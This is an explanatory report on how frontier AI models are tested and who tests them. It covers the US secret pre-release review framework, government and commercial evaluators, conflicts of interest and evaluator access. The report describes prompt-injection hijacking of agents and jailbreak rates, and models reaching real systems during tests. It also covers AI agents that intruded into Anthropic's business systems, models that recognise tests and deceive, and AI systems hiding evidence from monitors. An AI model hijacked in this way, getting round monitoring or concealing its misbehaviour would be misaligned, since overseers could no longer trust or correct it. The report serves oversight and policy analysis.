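On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the security agencies the leading role in testing models' hacking abilities. The order involves the Treasury secretary and the heads of two agencies. These are the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks. Budd and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describe a process that works roughly like this:

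1. The agencies develop classified tests and set a secret threshold.
2. The director of the NSA decides whether a model crosses the threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model".
3. The government asks the developer for access to the model for up to 30 days before any "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive it.
4. The director of the NSA decides whether developers and researchers may see the assessments.

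Developers take part voluntarily. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. It also objects that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Trusted partners gain an advantage because they can prepare for a new model's abilities before their competitors see them.

A separate voluntary framework was meant to fill in the details, including rules on confidentiality, insider risks and intellectual property. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft and that officials finished the framework by their August deadline. The White House decided to show it only to participating companies.

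Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither condition clearly. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, so it would not apply if the retailer's agent ran on one.

During the 30-day review, the government would store the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log who did. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. Test results from a nearly finished model apply more closely to the version customers will get, but the developer has less time to fix any faults.

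The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and gone to court (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

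In a letter of 30 October, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The office argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and also cited commercial confidentiality and legal privilege. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds by 6 November.

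The office had to list the records it withheld. One is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. In another 28 records, nearly all of them emails, officials told AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. The first dates from 25 June, so officials were approving partners five weeks before they finished the framework. The government also withheld the record it cites for its legal authority, a draft of the executive order.

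Keeping the questions in a hacking test secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them. The case for keeping seven pages of procedure secret is weaker, since the companies under review can already read them.

### CAISSI and the White House

White House officials have also gained influence over CAISSI itself. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier. Budd had addressed his letter to the same two officials.

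In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. Their account fits the October report, in which a White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leadership needed to be closer to the president's advisers.

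That explanation is the nearest thing to an official justification. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. According to ABC News, it instead issued a statement that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned a report on risks from his science advisers and would ensure continued American leadership.

Critics fear that officials could alter or mute CAISSI's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money, both of which would help it, since its budget is $10 million a year. Nobody has reported that an official changed a finding, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice such a change while the centre publishes nothing about American models.

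In terms of the formula for audit quality, the public's chance of hearing about a flaw can be close to zero even if the centre's staff are skilled and honest. The developer's chance may be much higher, and for some flaws this is enough, because the developer can repair the model for everyone. Informing the developer does not help when it disagrees with the finding or decides that a repair would cost too much.

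The centre's scientists have also lost some written protection. McKenzie (2026) reported in *Science Agencies Pull ‘Political Interference’ Protections From Scientific Integrity Policies* that the Commerce Department had removed references to the dangers of political interference from its policy documents. Scientists could cite such language when refusing an order, though it would not stop a determined official.

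British ministers have influenced AISI more openly. When they changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Publicly narrowing its remit is much less troubling than privately softening a result would be, because everyone can see what the institute no longer examines.

### The evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's reports on Chinese models are an obvious place to check for political bias. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reported that the American models did better on almost all of the 19 benchmarks.

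According to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*, agents based on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to be hijacked by malicious instructions as agents based on American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing messages, ran malware and stole data. In tests of jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety training), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

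The retailer worries most about hijacking, and to judge that risk it would need the actual hijacking rates as well as the ratio. If malicious instructions hijack an American agent in 0.5% of attempts, an agent hijacked 12 times as often has a rate of 6%. If the American agent's rate is 5%, the other agent's is 60%. The retailer might manage a 6% rate with a strict limit on refunds, but at 60% it should not connect the agent to its order database at all.

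One objection to the comparison is that it can partly measure how companies deliver their models, not just how they trained them. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so each customer can decide which safety filters to add, whereas customers use GPT-5 and Opus 4 through services that the developers control. However, OpenAI also publishes the weights of gpt-oss, so the objection does not apply when that model is compared with DeepSeek's.

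The jailbreaking result also depends on which tricks the testers used. The gap would be wide for a well-known trick that American developers had already trained their models to resist, and might be narrower for a new one. The cost comparison is even weaker. The evaluation found that one American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less on average, but this does not show that American models are generally cheaper.

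The evaluation also mixed security with politics and trade. It found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models, and it treated lower performance and adoption as shortcomings. Lower performance is a drawback for customers but reassuring in a test of dangerous capabilities. A body that worked only on security would have had less reason to report on adoption.

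The AI Action Plan called for evaluations like the US government's tests of DeepSeek's models, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. Lutnick, whose department ran the tests and also promotes American business, warned that relying on DeepSeek was "dangerous and shortsighted" (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*).

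None of this makes the results wrong. Anyone with enough computing power can download DeepSeek's models and test them again, so a false claim would have been risky to publish. Few outsiders, however, could repeat a test of an unreleased American model with its safeguards removed. Politics probably influenced the choice of subject and the way the government presented the findings.

NIST's later *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* was more restrained. It estimated that the model, which the centre tested in April 2026, was about eight months behind the frontier. The estimate combines results from a suite of benchmarks and places Chinese and American models on one timeline. It helps officials who want to know how long an American lead might last. The retailer would learn less from it, because a model that is eight months behind in ability could be better or worse than frontier models at resisting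 a hidden instruction.

### How public laboratories take outside work

The Federation of American Scientists proposes having federally funded research and development centres check the NSA's work. These centres are private or university-run institutions that work mainly for the US government. Its candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and two centres run by the nonprofits MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Their agreements with their sponsoring agencies restrict outside work, so they do not need developers' money and gain nothing from a particular result.

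However, these laboratories need the government's money, and the proposal would have them check a government agency. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors. The NSA also sponsors the centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The laboratories would be well placed to find faults in a developer's model, but it would be harder for them to tell the NSA that its threshold was wrong.

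Other public laboratories take on work for outsiders more readily. A US government laboratory can sign a cooperative research and development agreement with a company, university or nonprofit. Both may contribute staff, equipment and data, but only the partner may contribute money. CAISI has used such an agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, describes the aim as evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential.

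DualChem, a chemistry test for AI models, came from a similar agreement between CAISSI and the company Scale AI. The two announced their partnership in February 2025, and Scale published the test in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject. Scale contributed its experience in building tests, and the government contributed its knowledge of risks and its ability to bring people together.

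DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing and synthesising molecules. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem uses realistic questions whose answers could serve a good or a bad purpose, such as a method that might produce either a useful protein or a dangerous one.

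Scale ran the test on about 30 models. On average, they answered roughly half of the questions correctly, and the best models answered about 67% correctly. The models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from those of experts. Even when the models identified that an answer could be misused, they usually gave it. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

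Most people who ask how to synthesise a protein have good reasons, so answering an ambiguous question is not in itself a failure. The lack of any pattern in the models' refusals is more worrying, because it suggests that they do not depend on how risky the question is.

DualChem's questions are secret to keep developers from training models on them, so outsiders have to trust Scale and CAISSI that the questions are good. Scale has a commercial interest because it sells testing services to governments and companies, and its head of policy told FedScoop that it could build similar tests for any other subject the government cared about. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. Working with a public body does not remove these conflicts of interest, but because the government chose the subject, Scale could not simply pick one that suited Meta.

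In reimbursable work, an outside client pays a public laboratory's costs. The US Energy Department's national laboratories do such work for companies and other agencies, but they are not supposed to compete directly with private firms. The retailer could probably not hire one to test its refund agent, because commercial testers already offer that service. A developer that wanted to know whether its model revealed nuclear secrets would have a better case for hiring one. Anthropic has worked on this problem with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the American weapons laboratories.

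Some European public laboratories sell services to companies. France's national metrology and testing laboratory, LNE, is state-owned but charges companies for tests and certificates, including for AI. Germany's Fraunhofer institutes receive roughly a third of their research budget as basic public funding and must raise the rest through industry contracts and project grants. Fraunhofer researchers have also published a catalogue for assessing whether AI systems are trustworthy.

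A publicly owned laboratory with basic funding can more easily withstand losing a client, but buyers reading its reports should still ask who paid for the work.

NIST tests face-recognition software that vendors submit voluntarily, and it publishes the error rates of each named product. It charges vendors nothing, so they cannot suppress a bad result by threatening to withhold a fee.

### What only a state can bring

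States have information that private evaluators cannot buy. For example, an intelligence agency may know that a group has obtained a dangerous microbe but cannot turn it into a spray. A tester who knows this would check whether a model helps with making the spray, while one who doesn't might spend weeks testing whether it helps with obtaining the microbe. CEPA makes the general point that national institutes have security information that the companies lack.

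Security clearances matter because a tester has to know the correct answer to judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is correct, and that information is usually secret. A government can give its experts access to both the model and the secret information. Private organisations can employ people with clearances, but a government decides who gets a clearance and can revoke it.

Government evaluators in closely allied countries can also share their findings. Bradley describes the British institute's partnership with the US government as "very robust" and links it to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He can even imagine warnings going to China about a catastrophic risk, such as a model that could help build a biological weapon. A commercial tester bound by a developer's contract would find it much harder to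 send such a warning.

Developers do not pay AISI or CAISI, so neither has a fee to lose. A developer could still deny them access to its next model, but it would probably lose more goodwill by refusing a government than by refusing a small nonprofit, especially if it hoped to sell to that government.

These advantages help the public only if the results reach people outside government. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety in the United States, where a government agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets standards. An AI evaluator has to keep more information secret than a crash tester does, but it can publish scores without revealing its questions, as Scale did with DualChem.

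## What commercial firms and nonprofits sell, and to whom

Unlike the British and American government evaluators, private evaluators have to raise money from clients, investors or donors. The source of the money affects which tests they run and who reads the results. Most of their work consists of six services.

| Service | Who usually pays | What the payer receives | Who may see the results |
|---|---|---|---|
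| Fixed-term red-teaming | Developers and companies that deploy AI | A report on the attacks that worked, often with advice on repairs | The client, which may publish a summary |
| Automated testing subscription | Mostly companies that deploy AI | Software that runs thousands of attacks and repeats them after each update | The client's staff |
| Penetration test extended to AI | Companies that deploy AI | A ranked list of weaknesses in the whole application, usually with a retest after repairs | The client, and any customer or insurer it chooses to show |
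| Private benchmark | Developers, governments or donors | Scores on secret questions or tasks | The client, or everyone if the tester publishes the scores |
| Consultancy review | Large companies and public bodies | An opinion on policies, staff and controls, sometimes with tests | Managers and the board, occasionally a regulator |
| Public ranking | Donors, or the tester itself as advertising | Comparable scores for several products | Everyone |

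A red-teaming contract buys people's time, so a client that hires two specialists for three weeks learns what those two could break in that time. According to Sherwood News, red-teamers usually sign nondisclosure agreements covering details of the weaknesses they find. OpenAI does list the people and firms that took part in its red-teaming, so the public can know that Haize Labs, a New York start-up, tested GPT-4o without knowing which weaknesses it found. Whatever the result, OpenAI can say it used an outside tester, and Haize Labs can name a well-known client.

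Automated testing suits products that change often. The retailer's staff might rewrite the agent's instructions every week, so a team that tests it once a year would miss nearly every version. Software can repeat its attacks overnight, but it mostly tries variations on attacks its makers already know. Gray Swan, founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, sells such software. It also publishes rankings of models and gets new attacks by running contests that award prizes for breaking them.

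In an extended penetration test, the tester examines the AI and everything connected to it. The retailer's agent might correctly refuse to reveal an address while the system behind it saves every address in a log that all employees can open. A tester who only chatted with the agent would miss this.

### What developers buy

Irregular, an Israeli company founded in 2023, built its business around testing models' hacking abilities for developers. OpenAI cites Irregular's evaluations in its reports on GPT-4, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Anthropic used SOLVE, Irregular's scoring framework, to assess Claude 4's hacking risk, and the British government also uses it. A shared framework makes results easier to compare, but if SOLVE underrates some kind of attack, a developer and a government could both underrate it and treat their agreement as confirmation.

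The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading developers, says its members see outside tests as a possible complement to their own. A company's staff first assess what a model can do and then whether the protections are adequate. At either stage, outsiders can confirm a safety claim, check it with a different method or supply expertise the company lacks. The developer chooses when to bring them in and how deep their work goes. This is a sensible way to buy advice, but it also lets the developer decide which of its claims an outsider will examine.

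METR (2026) published a summary of one such test, carried out before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5. The testers used the model through its ordinary programming interface and gave it 38 of their hardest software tasks, hoping to set a quick upper limit on its abilities, but it did too well for them to set one. It solved some tasks that no public model they had tested had solved, though it sometimes misread subtle instructions. METR still concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on trends in earlier models and on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic, so readers have to trust Anthropic as well as METR.

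Some developers buy much broader work. Accenture's contract with Anthropic covers red-teaming, safeguard tests and alignment assessments, which examine whether a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Faculty, a British AI business that Accenture agreed to buy in January 2026, leads the work. Anthropic is also using SecureBio and talking to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Demand will probably keep growing, since Anthropic and other companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

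Developers sometimes compensate evaluators with computing or model access instead of a fee. Stan Ventures, a marketing agency, reports that OpenAI gives assessors money or subsidised computing and says it never ties payment to the results. METR says it accepts no funding from frontier developers, but that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens, the units in which developers bill for using a model. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Free tokens give a developer less influence over an evaluator than a fee that pays salaries, since METR could in principle buy its own. But frontier models are expensive to run for long tasks, so losing the free tokens might still hurt METR.

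### What companies that deploy AI buy

Far more companies deploy AI than build frontier models, and deployers need different tests. The retailer can give a tester its source code, its logs and a copy of its order database filled with invented customers, but not the model's weights, which it does not have. If the tester tricks the agent into paying a false refund, the retailer can lower the £100 limit or require an employee's approval that afternoon, but only the developer can retrain the model.

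Established security firms can do much of this work. Trail of Bits, a privately owned New York firm founded in 2012, had examined conventional software for about a decade before it built a machine learning practice. It publishes some reports when clients agree. Most reports for deployers never become public, with good reason, since thieves could exploit an unrepaired weakness in a refund system. The retailer's customers, whose addresses are at risk, usually cannot find out whether anyone tested the agent.

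Buyers can easily get the wrong test. Eric Syphard, head of AI at Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations do not measure how often a model introduces vulnerabilities into software or how much its answers to a prompt vary. He complained of a "performance-only view of the world". Booz Allen sells evaluations, so Syphard has an interest in calling other people's incomplete. But his point about variation is easy to check, for example by testing whether an agent that refuses a false refund claim one day pays it the next.

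A deployer normally loses money when a tester misses something. If thieves steal £5,000 through a retailer's AI agent a month after a clean report, the retailer has a reason to change testers. A developer is less likely to discover that its tester was wrong about a model's biological weapons risk, and if it does find out, much of the harm will fall on other people.

Deployers sometimes buy an evaluation to reassure customers rather than to find faults. A start-up that sells an AI agent to banks may need a report only because the banks' purchasing departments ask for one, and it will prefer a cheap, clean report to a thorough one. The same company might pay a different tester to find real faults before launch. Developers also buy tests for both reasons, often in the same contract. When reading a report, it helps to ask whether the client ordered it to fix the product or to reassure someone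 else.

### Owners, investors and donors

Irregular raised $80 million in two rounds. According to Calcalist, the venture capital firm Sequoia invested $30 million, and within weeks Sequoia, Redpoint, Swish Ventures and individual investors added about $50 million. Irregular (2025) names Assaf Rappaport, chief executive of the security company Wiz, as one of the individuals. Google, whose models Irregular tests, agreed in 2025 to buy Wiz. Irregular had annual revenue in the millions when it announced the funding, so its investors presumably expect it to grow many times over, which it could hardly do by selling tests to a handful of developers.

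Sequoia has also invested in frontier developers, including OpenAI and xAI. Suppose a fund has $50 million in a tester and $1 billion in a developer. A scandal that takes 5% off the developer's value costs the fund as much as the complete failure of the tester. The fund would therefore have a motive to soften the tester's findings about the developer, but venture investors do not usually see their companies' client reports, let alone edit them. A seat on the tester's board would give the fund more opportunity to influence those reports.

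Other firms are tied to AI developers through their founders, shareholders or clients. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Scale AI, which Meta partly owns, grades Meta's competitors. Accenture, a listed company, helps businesses install AI, including Claude. Anthropic presents this as an advantage because Accenture knows how businesses use the technology. That is true, but Accenture would also have to explain a harsh finding about Claude to clients that had installed it on Accenture's advice.

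METR, SecureBio and FAR.AI are nonprofits and have no shareholders. METR received a large grant in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which pools large donations. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has funded both SecureBio and FAR.AI. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, which makes him one example of the donors with stakes in AI companies that Bak-Coleman worries about. Such a donor might still want harsh evaluations, and nothing suggests that Moskovitz has influenced one. Nonprofit status also doesn't prevent personal ties to AI companies. METR examined a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents, and Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the incident is married to a man who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR's spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended.

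### Selling the test and the cure

Many testers also sell protection. In *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, Irregular says it is "building the defensive systems that will secure the next generation of AI". Gray Swan sells a filter that blocks attacks. Three companies that sell security products have bought start-ups that test AI for deployers. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and in 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI and Check Point bought Lakera.

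Suppose one of these companies tests the retailer's agent, reports 40 serious weaknesses and offers a filter that would close 38 of them. The company has an incentive to exaggerate the weaknesses until the retailer buys the filter, and then to find that the filter works. If the retailer pays it to repeat the test, the company is examining its own product, so it is now a first party for that part of the system, though it was a third party the year before. The retailer can avoid most of the problem by hiring someone else for the second test.

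There is a case for selling both testing and defences. People who build defences learn which attacks get through, and a small company can do little with a list of faults that doesn't include advice on repairs. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* makes a similar argument to investors, praising Irregular for attacking unreleased models and developing defences before the models are released. Conventional penetration testers have always suggested repairs, but the conflict of interest becomes serious when the tester earns much more from the repair than from the test.

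Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, is a harder case because it also sells a monitoring product, Watcher. In September Apollo argued that testing a finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, which began earlier in development. It also argued that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where it uses a model. Apollo may well be right, but because it sells monitoring, it would profit from finding gaps at a developer that used a competitor's monitor and from finding none at a developer that used Watcher.

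METR, which sells no monitor, has also tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. But METR depends on donors, whereas Watcher could bring Apollo income from companies that have no stake in how it judges OpenAI. An evaluator with many software customers might find it easier to offend a developer than one that relies on a few grants. If Apollo sells Watcher only to companies it does not evaluate, the product could make Apollo more independent on balance. If a developer under evaluation became a large customer, Apollo would fail the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the company. Apollo could settle most doubts by publishing a rule against selling Watcher to developers it evaluates.

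### A few large clients

The number of clients a tester has affects how well its reputation can protect it from pressure. Suppose two firms each earn £8 million a year, one from four developers paying £2 million each and the other from 400 deployers paying £20,000 each. At each firm, a client threatens to leave over an unwelcome finding. Suppose also that the client will certainly leave if the firm refuses to soften the report, and that the firm will lose all its business if it softens the report and anyone finds out.

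The firm with four clients keeps £6 million if it refuses and £8 million if it gives in without being exposed, so giving in pays if the chance of exposure is below 25%. The firm with 400 clients would lose £20,000 by refusing, so giving in pays only if that chance is below 0.25%. Real clients seldom threaten so openly, and many testers would refuse out of conscience. Still, concern for reputation is about a hundred times weaker as a safeguard for the firm with four clients. The AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to accept funding arrangements that would continue even after unflattering findings, which would remove the threat for embedded evaluators.

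When a few testers serve all the developers, one tester's mistake can also affect several of them. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real computer systems during tests that Irregular ran. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular that left machines running Claude connected to the internet, although the testers had told the model it had no access. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the firm had not configured the tests' isolation controls and had corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*.

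Irregular told all four developers in late July. They disclosed the incidents separately over about seven weeks, and Google went last (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). In August, when only three had come forward, Martin (2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*) asked the firm whether the fault had affected other clients. A spokesperson called the three incidents "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but declined to answer because an investigation was continuing. Google's disclosure the next month showed that at least one other client had been affected.

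A firm that owes its clients confidentiality may be unable to answer such a question, even when the error was its own. This mistake was hard to hide because it had outside victims. If Irregular had instead given all four developers a test that was too easy, nobody would have been hacked and the mistake might never have been discovered.

### Alarming findings as advertising

Frightening discoveries are good publicity for companies that sell security, which gives them a reason to be dramatic about products whose makers aren't their customers. They also have a reason to be tactful about their customers' products. Leonard Tang, the chief executive of Haize Labs, told Sherwood News that he and his co-founders started the company partly because nobody could take frontier developers at their word. He wanted a tester "totally divorced from any sort of conflict of interest", but OpenAI became one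 of the firm's customers.

Nonprofits also need attention, which can tempt them to exaggerate, but a ranking can limit that temptation by treating every product alike. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get a model to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It tested four models under identical conditions. The attacks succeeded against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but not against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that at least one developer already used, so that no company could easily call it impractical. Readers should know that FAR.AI has tested safeguards for OpenAI, whose model did well. But it also published results unfavourable to two large companies, which can dispute them by showing that the attacks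 fail.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral made an alarming finding when it got into Anthropic's business systems. Former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led, founded Cathedral. It acted under Anthropic's bug bounty, a standing offer to reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses. Anthropic had invited such research in general, but nobody commissioned Cathedral's work, and Anthropic did not agree a scope with it.

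In a draft report reviewed by The Washington Post, Cathedral said its AI agents took less than 12 hours to find a way in through third-party business software that Anthropic uses. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and internal messages. Cathedral called this a "wake-up call for every company in America". It also said it had followed good research practice and kept its access to data to the absolute minimum.

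Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which held some customers' business contact details and basic account records. It said that Cathedral had not accessed any conversations with Claude, source code or model weights, and had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers’ New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*). Anthropic told the Post that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the intrusion's significance for national security and of breaking the bounty's rules by not disclosing everything it had done.

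Both sides agree that Cathedral got in, and their timings can both be true if "less than 12 hours" covers only the successful route and "several days" includes the failed one. They disagree about how much the finding matters and whether Cathedral behaved properly. Outsiders cannot judge Cathedral's behavior without the full record of what the agents did.

The Post asked Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI coding company Cognition, to read the draft. He thought the problem was significant and common to many companies, but he also thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Post's reporting.

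Cathedral was independent of Anthropic because it needed neither a fee nor permission from the company to publish, but it was not a disinterested tester. It was only months old and had a lot to gain from attention. It had raised $160 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion and had contracts with at least three federal agencies. Its investors include Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz, which have both backed competitors of Anthropic, and a partner from each firm sits on its board. One founder, Gavin Kliger, used to be the Pentagon's chief data officer and was reportedly involved in the department's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic also had a strong interest in making the intrusion sound small.

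After this episode, the retailer has reason to ask how much of its account Anthropic's suppliers can see. The episode is not evidence of whether a hidden instruction in a returns form could hijack an agent built on Claude.

### When the market rewards accuracy

Private testers have some advantages over public ones. SecureBio's specialists helped build a test of practical virology that few general security firms could have written. Firms can hire people at market salaries and assemble a team in days. Even the British government uses Irregular to help vet models' hacking abilities. Brundage and colleagues argue that with private auditors, the public would not have to rely entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and speed. An organisation that lacks some skill can subcontract or join a consortium.

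Some conflicts of interest also drive customers away. After Meta bought its stake in Scale in 2025, Google, then Scale's largest customer, reportedly planned to take its business elsewhere. Most of that business was preparing training data, and Google was probably worried that a competitor would learn its plans. Clients protect themselves well against a supplier that might leak their secrets, but they have less reason to leave one whose reports are too favorable.

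Repeat business encourages accuracy when the client suffers from a tester's errors and can trace them to the tester. A retailer that counts the false refunds its AI agent issues each month is in that position. It can plant a few known faults in copies of the agent, have two testers examine them, and keep whichever tester finds more. A developer could run the same trial with a model it had deliberately weakened. But the public, which bears much of the risk from a frontier model, has no contract with the tester and cannot replace it.

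## Access and the right to publish

An evaluator can find only the faults its access exposes, and its contract limits which of those it can publish. Developers and evaluators used to keep most of these terms private. In autumn 2026, some of the evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing theirs, so outsiders can now compare them.

### What each kind of access reveals

Hurel and colleagues sort access into three levels. With black-box access, a tester sends the model prompts and reads its answers, as any customer can. Gray-box access adds some internals, such as the probability of each possible next word, the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) or the ability to train the model further on the tester's own examples. With white-box access, the tester gets the weights, the signals inside the network as it runs, and full records of how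 the developer built it. Documents, logs and staff interviews mostly help answer questions about the company.

| What the evaluator gets | A claim it can check | A claim it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box access | The model refuses these 500 dangerous requests | The model lacks the knowledge to answer them |
| Gray-box access | The model seldom comes close to answering them | The model never suspects a test without writing so in its reasoning |
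| White-box access | The model behaves as well when it cannot recognise a test | Staff act on warnings about the model |
| Documents | The company's tests support its conclusion | Staff follow the written procedure |
| Logs | Somebody reviewed every serious alert last month | No incident escaped the monitoring |
| Staff interviews | Safety staff know how to stop a release | The monitoring catches 95% of attacks |

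Gray-box access helps testers find rare failures. Suppose the model behind the retailer's agent refuses a dangerous request 99.9% of the time. Few people would repeat the request often enough to get a compliant answer, but an attacker could use software to do it. A black-box tester would have to send the request about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A tester who can read the word probabilities might see after a single attempt that the model had a 0.1% chance of starting a compliant answer.

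The three levels don't cover whether the developer has switched off the safeguards, which matters a great deal. OpenAI reports that AISI tested its models' hacking skills with the cyber classifiers (filters that block hacking requests) disabled. This let AISI learn about the models' underlying ability without needing the weights. An ordinary customer could not have measured that ability.

White-box access matters most when a model can tell that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can both deceive and recognise tests could appear harmless until its release. A tester with white-box access can look for internal signals that accompany this recognition, weaken them, and see whether the model behaves worse. These methods are immature, so a reassuring result is weak evidence, but a tester who can only send prompts can't use them.

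Documents let an evaluator check a developer's reasoning. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey about using the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, its broad questions and their framing. However, the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) points out that documents describe how a company intends its protections to work, which can differ from how they work under stress.

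Finding out how protections work in practice requires attacking them or reading the logs. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI and, according to METR, got a similar result. METR has also warned that AI systems could cover up evidence of their misbehavior, so an evaluator who relies on logs needs to know whether the agents under examination can edit them.

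Interviews help evaluators find out what to look for. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that employees "help you find your blind spots". For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor was off for a week in October. No evaluator would have thought to ask about this, but the evaluator would still have to confirm it.

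### The contracts side by side

Before the first embedded evaluators, outsiders with good access mostly got early versions of a model. In answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors the launch candidates for its model o3 as well as early checkpoints, which are versions saved during development. It named the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among its partners.

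Anthropic went much further in October 2026, when it began giving six METR staff employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. They can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to a Japanese report on the announcement (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

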